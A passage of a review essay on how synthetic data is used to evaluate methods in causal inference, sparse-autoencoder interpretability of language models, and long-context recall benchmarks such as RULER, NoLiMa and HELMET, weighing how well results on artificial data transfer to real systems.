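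Gentzel and colleagues also used the software data to test directly whether algorithms rank the same on synthetic data as on real data. They fitted causal models to the real data from three systems, generated synthetic data from the models, and ran three algorithms on both. Some of the rankings agreed for the network data, but they differed considerably for the Postgres data. Although the experiment was small, its conditions were unusually favourable to synthetic data because the generators had been fitted to the real data.

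Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position*, a paper on causal machine learning, that synthetic experiments are indispensable. Real data never show what would have happened to a vaccinated person without the vaccine. Trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and the few good datasets come mostly from biology and the social sciences. Only a simulation lets a researcher know every answer and change one condition at a time.

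They blame the field's problems on careless use of simulations, and propose four rules:

- Use synthetic data first, before trusting semi-synthetic generators.
- State every design choice, including the range of causal models, the questions, the training data, the program that generates the examples and how often it produces each kind.
- Test methods outside their assumptions as well as inside them, and add complications one at a time.
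- Develop shared testing platforms, so that results from different papers are comparable.

Their example of the third rule uses CausalNF, a method for predicting individual outcomes that assumes smooth, reversible relations between variables. CausalNF was only slightly less accurate when the noise broke this assumption. In another case, two causal models produced identical observations but different answers about individuals. CausalNF's answers always matched the same model, and had large errors whenever the other was true. A test on data that met the assumption would have revealed neither result.

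The argument that researchers need simulated data because real data lack the true answers is strongest for individual outcomes. It is weaker for averages, because a randomized trial can measure an average effect without knowing any individual one. It fails for the software experiments by Gentzel and colleagues, because a researcher can reset a database and run the same query again. But results from those experiments may not transfer to other settings either, since an algorithm that predicts query times may still fail on patients.

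The history of the variance clue partly supports both sides. Reisach and colleagues could expose it because they knew the true graphs and could change the scale of the data while keeping everything else the same, which is the kind of controlled experiment that Poinsot and colleagues defend. Yet openness about design choices would probably not have prevented the mistake. The range of the weights was known, but few people paid attention to its effect on the variances until 2021. Requiring researchers to describe what their generator produces will reveal such a clue only if someone thinks to measure it.

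The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gentzel and colleagues accept simulations as a first step, and Poinsot and colleagues concede that simulations leave out unknown influences and need real experiments beside them. Both could accept a simulation as a necessary test. They still disagree about how much a paper can claim after its method passes, and Gentzel and colleagues have the better case on that question. They would call most studies without real interventions exploratory, and an exploratory claim is about the most that passing a test on data matching a method's own assumptions can support.

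### Generators fitted to a real dataset

A possible compromise is to let a real dataset shape the generator. *Validating Causal Inference Methods* (Parikh, Varjao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system called Credence, which trains neural networks to imitate a particular dataset, then generates similar data with known treatment effects. An analyst can run several estimators on the artificial data and choose the one that does best.

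But the data cannot determine every part of the generator. Suppose that people who took a training course earn $2,000 a year more than similar people who did not. The course may have raised their earnings by $2,000, or it may have had no effect and more motivated people may have signed up. If nobody recorded motivation, both explanations fit the data equally well. An estimator that returns $2,000 is right under the first explanation and $2,000 too high under the second.

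Credence users must specify two functions. One gives the treatment effect for each kind of person, and the other gives the hidden confounding, which is how much outcomes would differ between people who chose the treatment and similar people who did not if both groups had received the same treatment. Two further settings determine how closely the generator must follow these functions when they conflict with the data. Parikh and colleagues recommend trying a range of functions.

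They tested Credence on two cases where a randomized experiment had measured the true average effect. One was a US employment programme that raised incomes by about $886, and the other was Project STAR, a study of class sizes in Tennessee. They trained Credence on non-randomized data from each, with both functions set to zero, and reported that it ranked the estimators much as the experiments did. In both cases, however, the estimators had very similar average errors, so there was little ranking to reproduce. In tests on simulated data, Credence recovered the correct ranking when the user's assumptions broadly agreed with the truth.

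Other generators of this type can be unstable. Poinsot and colleagues examined RealCause, which many recent papers use, on the IHDP data. In the run from the original paper, its average treatment effect was off by 0.17 from the true value of 4.02. With other random seeds the error reached 1.77, and on other versions of the dataset it reached 9.45. The ranking of estimators also changed, and the best method in one run could be among the worst in another.

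*Improving Generative Methods for Causal Evaluation via Simulation-Based Inference* (Amaranath, Muralikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the dependence on a single guess. With its method, SBICE, the user gives a range of plausible values for settings such as the treatment effect and the hidden confounding. SBICE draws values from this range, generates a dataset from each draw, and keeps the values whose datasets are closest to the real one. It repeats this with a stricter standard of closeness each time, which narrows the range. The user can then generate test data from the narrower range.

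Amaranath and colleagues measured the improvement by training a classifier to tell generated data from the source data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated the two perfectly.

| Source data | Generator | Score with the user's range | Score with the narrowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | Linear formulas | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Simulated, non-linear | Formulas of the same family | 0.97 | 0.53 |
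| Simulated, non-linear | Neural network | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Employment programme, randomized | Neural network | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Employment programme, non-randomized | Neural network | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Project STAR | Neural network | 0.94 | 0.93 |

SBICE worked well on the simulated sources but hardly at all on the real ones. In the first two rows, the generator used the same kind of formulas as the source, so these rows are tests on matched data too. Amaranath and colleagues also tried generators with the wrong formulas and found that SBICE still helped as long as the generator could produce data resembling the source. On the three real datasets, the neural network could not produce such data for any treatment effect in the range, and narrowing the range cannot correct a generator's other errors.

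The user of SBICE still has to choose the generator, the initial range, the measure of closeness and when to stop. For the real datasets, the researchers also assumed there was no hidden confounding. Without that assumption, they could not have used the data to separate hidden confounding from the treatment effect, for the same reason as in the training course example. When the two can't be separated, the narrowed range still contains every combination that fits, and the user's initial beliefs determine how much weight each one gets.

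## Sparse autoencoders on artificial activations

Researchers in causal discovery have a few real systems, such as the Postgres database, in which they can find the right answer by experiment. Researchers trying to identify the concepts inside a large language model have no such system, so they rely heavily on artificial data.

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an *activation*. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers commonly assume that each concept, or *feature*, has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the few features present at that point in the text. If the directions overlap slightly, a model can store more features than an activation has numbers.

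A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network meant to undo this sum. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, almost all of which are zero. Its decoder has one fixed direction for each latent and adds up the directions of the active latents to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt activation is accurate and few latents are active. If this works, one latent might be active only on legal terms and another only on DNA sequences.

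Researchers can measure only how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds a real model's activations, but with artificial activations they can also check whether its latents are the true features.

### A generator with the same form as the tool

The standard generator produces each activation $x$ as

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and $c_i$ is its strength. The autoencoder's decoder computes

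$$\hat x=\sum_{j} z_j\,d_j$$

plus a constant, where $z_j$ is the value of latent $j$ and $d_j$ is its learned direction. If the learned directions equal the true ones, and each latent equals the strength of its feature, the decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly. The generator therefore contains exactly the structure that the tool assumes.

Researchers often match the autoencoder's size to the data as well. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, with exactly five features present in each activation. By default, its autoencoders also have 100 latents and keep exactly five active, a match nobody could ensure with a real model.

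Sparse autoencoders can still fail such a test, because only the decoder has the same form as the generator. The encoder has to find the active features in a single step, from one weighted sum per latent. When directions overlap, an active feature also raises the weighted sums of latents for neighbouring features, and one step may not be enough to tell which features are active. Training also optimizes for accurate reconstruction rather than for finding the true directions.

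### The assumption in each design

Sparse autoencoders differ mainly in the rule that determines which latents are active. In a ReLU autoencoder, a latent is active if its weighted sum is above zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Projecting Assumptions* what each of these rules assumes about the data. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK keeps only the $k$ most active latents, and which ones it keeps depends mainly on the direction of the activation, so it assumes that concepts differ in angle. Because it always uses $k$ latents, it also assumes that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

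They tested this on artificial data in which each concept is a Gaussian cluster, a round cloud of points. The first experiment had two dimensions, with some clusters far from the origin and others closer in. A straight line could separate a far cluster from all the others, but not a near one. They used F1 to score how well each latent detected a cluster. F1 combines precision (the share of the latent's detections that are right) with recall (the share of the cluster's points that it detects).

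ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on a far cluster and never exceeded 0.5 on a near one. A latent gets an F1 of 0.5 if it is active on all of its own cluster and on two others of the same size, because its recall is then 1 and its precision is one third. TopK did fairly poorly on both clusters.

The second experiment used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK's error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so $k=8$ was enough for the 6-dimensional cluster but far too low for the 126-dimensional one. ReLU and JumpReLU could use more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters, and their errors stayed below 20% for nearly all of them.

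Hindupur and colleagues then designed their own autoencoder, SpaDE, to handle both problems. Each SpaDE latent has a reference point, and the latents whose points are closest to the activation become active. The number of active latents can vary, but their values always add up to 1. SpaDE had an F1 of 1 on both the near and far clusters, and it adapted to the number of dimensions in the second experiment.

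SpaDE predictably succeeded on this data, because it assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and separate round clusters satisfy that assumption. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE's latents may mix concepts that are not separated by distance. They present SpaDE as an example of fitting a design to the data, not as the best design for every purpose.

Their other two experiments are better evidence, because a trained network produced the activations. In the first, they trained a two-layer language model on sentences from an artificial English grammar and treated the parts of speech as concepts. SpaDE's best latents again reached an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. TopK needed a different $k$ for each part of speech to get its error below 5%. The second experiment used activations from DINOv2, a vision model, on photographs of ten kinds of object. SpaDE had the best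 detector for every kind, and its detectors for a few kinds, including French horns, were perfect.

Even so, the choice of concepts favoured SpaDE. Each word in these sentences has one part of speech, and each photograph belongs to one class, so the activations tend to form clusters. Hindupur and colleagues list this restriction to mutually exclusive concepts as a limitation. In the standard generator, many features are present at once, in any combination. SpaDE's weighted average of reference points describes a position in a cluster more naturally than a sum of 20 independent features.

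### Accurate rebuilding with the wrong features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used the standard generator with far more features per dimension than most earlier tests. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32, which is typical of autoencoders for real models. In the first version of the test, every feature had the same 0.625% chance of being present, so activations contained 20 features on average. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true number of features and the average number present.

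The tests covered four sparse autoencoder designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of activations, so the number of active latents can vary from one activation to the next. Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders each explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which might seem reasonable on a real model, but they found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features.

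Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK succeeded even though this limit did not fit the data exactly, since the number of features present varied around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

In the second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, closer to the long tail of rare features in real models. All four designs now scored the same on the standard measure of accuracy, explaining 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

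Under the generator's formula, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all feature occurrences, while the rarest 57% together make up only 1.4%. Learning all of those rare features would therefore hardly reduce an autoencoder's average error.

Wrong directions can also reconstruct an activation well. Of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. An encoder could subtract that part and repeat the search on the remainder. If each step removed 12% of what was left, twenty steps would leave less than a tenth of the original squared length. Later steps would probably remove somewhat less, but having many directions helps reconstruction even if none is a true feature.

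The same crowding makes the test harder than the real task in one respect. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36. With the same ratio of directions to dimensions, it would be about 0.09 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, because real features are also correlated, but real features may also overlap much less. Failing a matched test is strong evidence against a method only if the test is no harder than real use. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the first version was at least solvable.

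### Random baselines on a real language model

On real models, researchers have to judge autoencoders by indirect measures. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight of these measures into a standard suite. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an autoencoder could score on such measures when it was prevented from learning features properly. Their baselines serve the same purpose as sorting variables by variance does in causal discovery.

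Three sparse autoencoders each keep some of their weights at or near random values. The first fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains only the encoder. The second has a "soft-frozen" decoder, which lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The third fixes the encoder's weights at random values and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds.

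The table shows results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, of which an average of 160 are active. The probing tests measure how well a simple classifier can identify a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, from the one or five most useful latents. Guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers change latents to alter one fact without affecting others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

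| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict which texts would activate that latent. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained version and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

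Their conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. The headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, but no single baseline does well on both. Across two language models and three layers, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version was run only three times, and many of the remaining comparisons might also have become significant with more runs.

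The soft-frozen decoder can also partly learn true features. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with a true feature, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a minimum similarity to the starting point of 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity with a true feature to about 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, which partly answers the objection.

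The results show that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict against autoencoders.

They also ran the baselines for TopK, which had done best on artificial data, and found that the frozen versions again came close to the trained one. They infer that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified data. But if the real-model measures cannot distinguish learned features from random ones, they also cannot show that TopK failed to learn features. Whether its advantage carries over to real models is still unknown.

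### A more realistic generator

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, also builds activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, but gives the features a more complicated structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and their frequencies fall off as word frequencies do. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent never occur together. A stronger parent also makes its children stronger, and features have weak random correlations with one another.

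Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend autoencoders with only 4,096 latents because they expect any real model to have more features than its autoencoder has latents. They also found that the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour in their generator is about 0.15, which they estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Their generator is much closer to a real model in this respect than the one with 100 dimensions.

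Matryoshka, the best design tested, had an average F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the true features. Its learned directions had an average similarity of 0.78 with the true directions they were matched to.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso intend the benchmark as a necessary test, but it sets no score that a design must reach to pass. Every design scores below perfect, and researchers still use several of them. In practice the benchmark ranks designs, and the ranking is useful only if it also holds for real models.

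Later users have also changed the benchmark's settings. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) evaluates a new method on SynthSAEBench. Its main experiment uses 16,384 latents, exactly the number of true features, which removes one way in which the benchmark was more realistic than its predecessors. It also switches off the link between the strengths of parent and child features. A second experiment returns to 4,096 latents.

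The benchmark's most useful finding so far is that matching pursuit, the design mentioned in the first section, rebuilds activations well without learning the true features. Matching pursuit picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains.

To find out why matching pursuit rebuilds activations so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other designs explained less of the variance, while matching pursuit explained more but recovered the features less well. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild activations, much as in the calculation with 20 random steps above.

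### Reproducing what is already known

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench carry over to real models because it reproduces five effects that researchers had already seen there:

- Matryoshka has the best latents even though it rebuilds activations poorly.
- Matching pursuit rebuilds activations well but has poor latents.
- Autoencoders are worse detectors than ordinary classifiers trained with the right answers. On SynthSAEBench, such classifiers had an average F1 of 0.97.
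- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally well.

The last three results would also appear with many unrealistic generators. A classifier trained with correct labels usually beats a tool trained without them. Letting more latents become active almost inevitably catches more true cases and adds more false ones. JumpReLU and BatchTopK both apply a cut-off to similar weighted sums, so their results should be similar.

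The first two effects are stronger evidence, because the quality of the latents could easily have followed reconstruction accuracy. Both effects persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the family trees. This makes them more robust, but because they appear under very different settings, they are little help in judging whether those settings are realistic.

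The first effect also depends on how the autoencoders are trained or scored. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own versions on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last of four designs. With 20 active latents, its average similarity to the true features was 0.309, compared with 0.322 for BatchTopK and 0.644 for TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested. Korznikov and colleagues used different training settings and a different measure of similarity from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who had changed the training to reduce the number of Matryoshka latents that were rarely active when few were allowed to be.

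The argument is also somewhat circular. The five effects count as facts about real models partly because of scores on SAEBench, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench to check whether SAEBench's measures can be trusted. He trained 35 autoencoders on the artificial data, where their true quality is known, and compared that quality with their scores on artificial versions of the measures. Probing scores followed true quality fairly well, but scores on a test of whether removing certain latents corrects a biased classifier did not. At its usual setting, this test ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

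This verdict depends on the generator too. When Chanin varied the settings of SynthSAEBench within reasonable limits, the correlation between that measure and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though he ran each variant only once, so some of the spread may be noise. His case against the measure is stronger because he also found that on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, the score got worse with some settings as the autoencoders trained.

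### Predictions about real models

Reproducing these effects is a modest achievement, because the benchmark's designers already knew about them and included difficulties such as family trees because they were known to cause trouble. A much better test of transfer is to make a prediction using artificial data and then check it on a real model.

In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a 2026 blog post, one of the benchmark's creators describes using Anthropic's Claude to improve autoencoders on SynthSAEBench. Claude ran its own experiments in a loop, with occasional suggestions from him. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the classifiers trained with the right answers. One of the main changes, adapted from a 2010 paper that Claude found, lets the encoder refine its choice of latents over several steps. A reader reported that his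 own Claude agents had reached 0.989 with a different change.

The changes that closed the whole gap on the benchmark have not yet produced a clear gain on a real model, though the evidence is incomplete. The new encoder seemed to break at the setting that worked on the benchmark, and at weaker settings its effect was too small to separate from noise. The post's author estimates that a proper test of one change on real models can cost over $1,000. He suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to this one artificial model, and he planned to build a varied set of them. Fresh activations from the same generator would not have exposed this fault, for the reasons given in the first section.

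Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, had more success with a different generator. They began with activations from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and found that some concepts lie along curves or curved surfaces. The days of the week form a ring, for example, and years, colours and temperatures also have smooth shapes. Moving an activation gradually from the Wednesday position to the Thursday position changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape. The standard generator has no such shapes, because each of its features is a single direction that varies only in strength.

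They therefore built a generator from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions, with only a few shapes present at a time. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on its output. When very few latents could be active, the autoencoder broke each shape into unrelated pieces. When about four could be active, a small group of latents covered the whole shape. With more, the autoencoder spread the shape over many overlapping latents, which they call dilution.

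Autoencoders of five designs, with 64 to 256 active latents, also showed dilution on Llama's activations, using many more latents for each shape than the shape has dimensions. This agrees with the artificial data only loosely, because a real activation contains many more concepts, so 64 active latents in Llama are not comparable with 64 in the simulation. A method for grouping latents that tend to activate together, or to exclude each other, recovered the shapes in the artificial data and then found groups for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such grouping unreliable, because many latents respond to several concepts.

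Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that since autoencoders fall short even when every feature is a true direction, the fault lies in the autoencoders and not in the assumption that features are directions. Their results support the claim that autoencoders are at fault, although part of the shortfall comes from the small number of latents. According to the post on Claude's experiments, even a decoder trained on the true feature strengths reached a similarity of only about 0.87 with 4,096 latents. But their results don't clear the assumption, which may also cause failures. SynthSAEBench can't reveal those failures because its generator always satisfies the assumption, so an autoencoder could score perfectly on it and still split the days of the week into fragments.

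## Language models and the recall of planted facts

Checking whether a language model can find something in a long document is much easier than identifying the concepts inside the model, because a tester can plant a fact in the document and ask for it. Developers use such tests to judge finished models, and researchers use small versions to choose between model designs before anyone pays to train a large one.

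### Needles and haystacks

Greg Kamradt published the best-known version, the needle-in-a-haystack test, in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence about San Francisco (the needle) into a long run of essays by the programmer Paul Graham (the haystack) and adds a question about it at the end. The tester then varies the sentence's position and the amount of text to find the depths and lengths at which a model fails to recall it.

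Most models soon passed this test, so *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced 13 tasks, most of them harder. Its basic needle is a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". The question gives the key, "long-context", and the model has to return the value, 12345. The other tasks vary this format or replace it.

| Kind of task | What the text contains | What the model must return |
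|---|---|---|
| Single needle | One key with its value | The value |
| Multiple keys | Several needles with different keys | The value for one key |
| Multiple values | Several needles with the same key | All the values |
| Multiple queries | Several needles with different keys | The values for several keys |
| Variable tracking | Scattered statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, X3 = X2 | Every variable equal to 12345 |
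| Word counting | A long list of words | The most frequent words |
| Question answering | A paragraph with the answer, among others from the same dataset | The answer |

Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 models on 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their pass mark was the average score of an older model, Llama-2-7B, on texts of 4,000 tokens. Nearly all the models were close to perfect at finding a single needle. Every model's developer claimed it could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only half the models passed at that length.

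### Matching and copying

The single needle is easy because of how a transformer, the design behind most large language models, moves information around. Each layer has several attention heads. At the current token, a head computes a score $s_i$ for every earlier position $i$, which measures how well that position matches the current one. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

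and copies forward an average of the information at those positions, weighted by $w_i$.

Two attention layers are enough to find a repeated word and copy whatever followed it. Suppose the text contains the word "long-context" directly before 12345, and the question ends with "long-context". In the first layer, a head copies "long-context" into the position of 12345. In the second, a head at the end of the question gives that position its highest score and copies the number from there. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained tiny transformers to copy sequences of 500 tokens. Two-layer models copied perfectly with 16 numbers per token, while single-layer models needed at least 128.

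The needle test produces data that suit the way attention retrieves information, because it places the answer right beside words that the question repeats. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduces a test on whole novels, adds that the needle is easier to retrieve because it has nothing to do with the text around it.

The formula for the weights also shows why length matters more when the match is weaker. Suppose that one position out of $n$ has the score $s$ and all the others have 0. The right position then gets the weight

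$$w=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n-1}$$

If an exact match gives the planted fact a score of 15, its attention weight is over 99.9% in a text of 1,000 tokens and 99% in one of 32,000. If a looser association gives it a score of 9, the weight falls from 89% to 20% between the same two lengths. These scores are invented, and a real model has many attention heads that can correct one another, but a test with exact matches can miss a weakness that appears with looser associations.

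Similar needles cause a different problem. If an attention head gives four needles equal scores, the right one gets at most a quarter of its attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes a memory design that scored 100%, 98% and 100% on RULER's three single-needle tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B and texts of 128,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell when three other needles had the same format as the right one. Its average over all 13 tasks was a point higher than ordinary attention's, but it scored lower on variable tracking and one of the question-answering tasks.

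### Questions that share no words with the answer

In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) kept the planted sentence but removed most of the words it shared with the question. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses the benchmark, gives an example in which the planted sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because the word "Dresden" does not appear in or near the planted sentence.

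Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens. All did well on texts under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half as well as they had on the short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Models that reason step by step before answering also did poorly on long texts.

The short texts act as a control. GPT-4o answered almost every question when the text was short, so it had the necessary knowledge, and the loss must come from the length. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the loss to the attention mechanism, which is less able to find the sentence in a long text when there is no exact match.

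A wrong answer alone does not show whether a model failed to find the planted sentence or failed to use it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer, which helps to separate the two failures. Its title attributes the problem to retrieval. But *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), as its title indicates, finds that length reduces performance even when a model retrieves everything it needs. Both can be true, and a single-needle test would detect neither problem in a model that matches words well.

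### Planted facts and useful work

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) made the first large comparison between planted-fact tests and practical tasks. It evaluated 59 models on seven categories of work. One was synthetic recall, and the others included answering questions from retrieved passages, ranking passages by relevance, writing answers with citations, and summarizing novels and legal documents.

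A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across 35 models trained to follow instructions and tested at 128,000 tokens, the rank correlation with every practical category was at most 0.8 for the original needle test and below 0.85 for RULER's average score.

Yen and colleagues call these correlations weak. That seems fair, because the 35 models range from very poor to very good and a better model tends to be better at everything, which would raise the correlation between most tests. If both scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.8 means that the two tests put about four out of five pairs of models in the same order. Developers usually choose between similar models, and the tests agree less often on those. If the candidates' recall scores vary only a third as much as those of the whole group, the same calculation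 gives agreement on fewer than two pairs in three.

A few of their results at 128,000 tokens show how far apart the scores can be. The second column combines four harder recall tasks, three of them from RULER.

| Model | Original needle | Harder recall | Retrieved passages | Ranking | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 91.0 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
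| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 90.7 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 95.2 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100.0 | 90.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |

Four of the five models got a perfect score on the needle test, but their citation scores ranged from 2.9 to 44.3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only model that failed the needle test, was among the best at practical tasks. It also scored 91% on the harder recall tasks, so it clearly could find planted facts. The prompt or the form of its answers probably caused the failure.

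The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar false alarm caused by the test's format. During training, the model scored about zero on RULER's question-answering tasks because it continued the list of questions instead of answering. The developers chose not to add RULER-style questions to the training data, since that would have raised the score without improving the model's ability. A failed needle test is therefore strong evidence against a model only after the tester has read some of the wrong answers.

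Yen and colleagues found that recall tasks with similar, competing planted facts predicted scores on practical tasks better than the original test did. Most models scored either perfectly or almost zero on the original test, while their scores on the harder tasks varied more. HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine two relevant passages among many related ones, predicted practical scores better still. But practical tasks did not always predict one another. Scores for writing with citations, for example, correlated poorly with scores in most other categories. So even a realistic test can predict performance on a different kind of work poorly, and the artificial text explains only part of the weak correlations.

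### Three methods with the same needle scores

*CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent and better controlled example. It compares three ways of encoding each token's position in one model, Llama-3-8B. The standard method, RoPE, rotates pairs of numbers at different speeds as the position increases. The slowest pairs never complete a full turn in the short texts of the model's original training, so on longer texts they take values that did not occur in that training. HardClip sets some of the slow rotations to zero, and the new method, CoPE, fades them out gradually. Li and colleagues gave all three versions the same further training on texts of up to 64,000 tokens.

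From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, every version scored at least 97% on RULER's needle tasks, with one key and with several. At 64,000 tokens, the only needle score below 96% was HardClip's 89% with several keys. The methods' scores still differed on the practical tasks, which come from HELMET. These are the results at 64,000 tokens.

| Method | One key | Several keys | Retrieved passages | Document questions | Summaries |
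|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.7 | 96.0 | 62.8 | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| HardClip | 99.3 | 89.3 | 59.7 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| CoPE | 99.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 15.1 | 30.9 |

A developer with only the single-key scores would have had no reason to prefer CoPE, although its summaries scored almost three times as high as RoPE's. Li and colleagues designed CoPE themselves, and chance in training could explain small differences in the table. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one in summaries, and CoPE was ahead on summaries at every length tested.

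Commercial models have also achieved perfect scores on some hard recall tasks. *Merlin* (2026) used RULER to check that a program for removing repeated text from prompts does no harm. Without the program, Gemini answered all 50 questions correctly at both 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on a task that requires finding one long random identifier among many. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, Claude scored 76% at 8,000 tokens and 74% at 16,000, and GPT-5.1 scored 76% at 8,000. With 50 questions, these scores have a standard error of about 6 points. The figures come from different models. The texts were fairly short, and doubling their length barely changed Claude's score, so many of the errors probably come from the questions or the marking.

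Practical tests leave more room for improvement. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026) studies ways to store a text in a model's parameters instead of its prompt. With the Qwen3.5 models, even a simple method of this kind did well on RULER's easiest needle task, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the two harder ones. On LongBench, a collection of more realistic tasks, scores were limited even when the model had the full text in its prompt.

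### Recall as a way to choose an architecture

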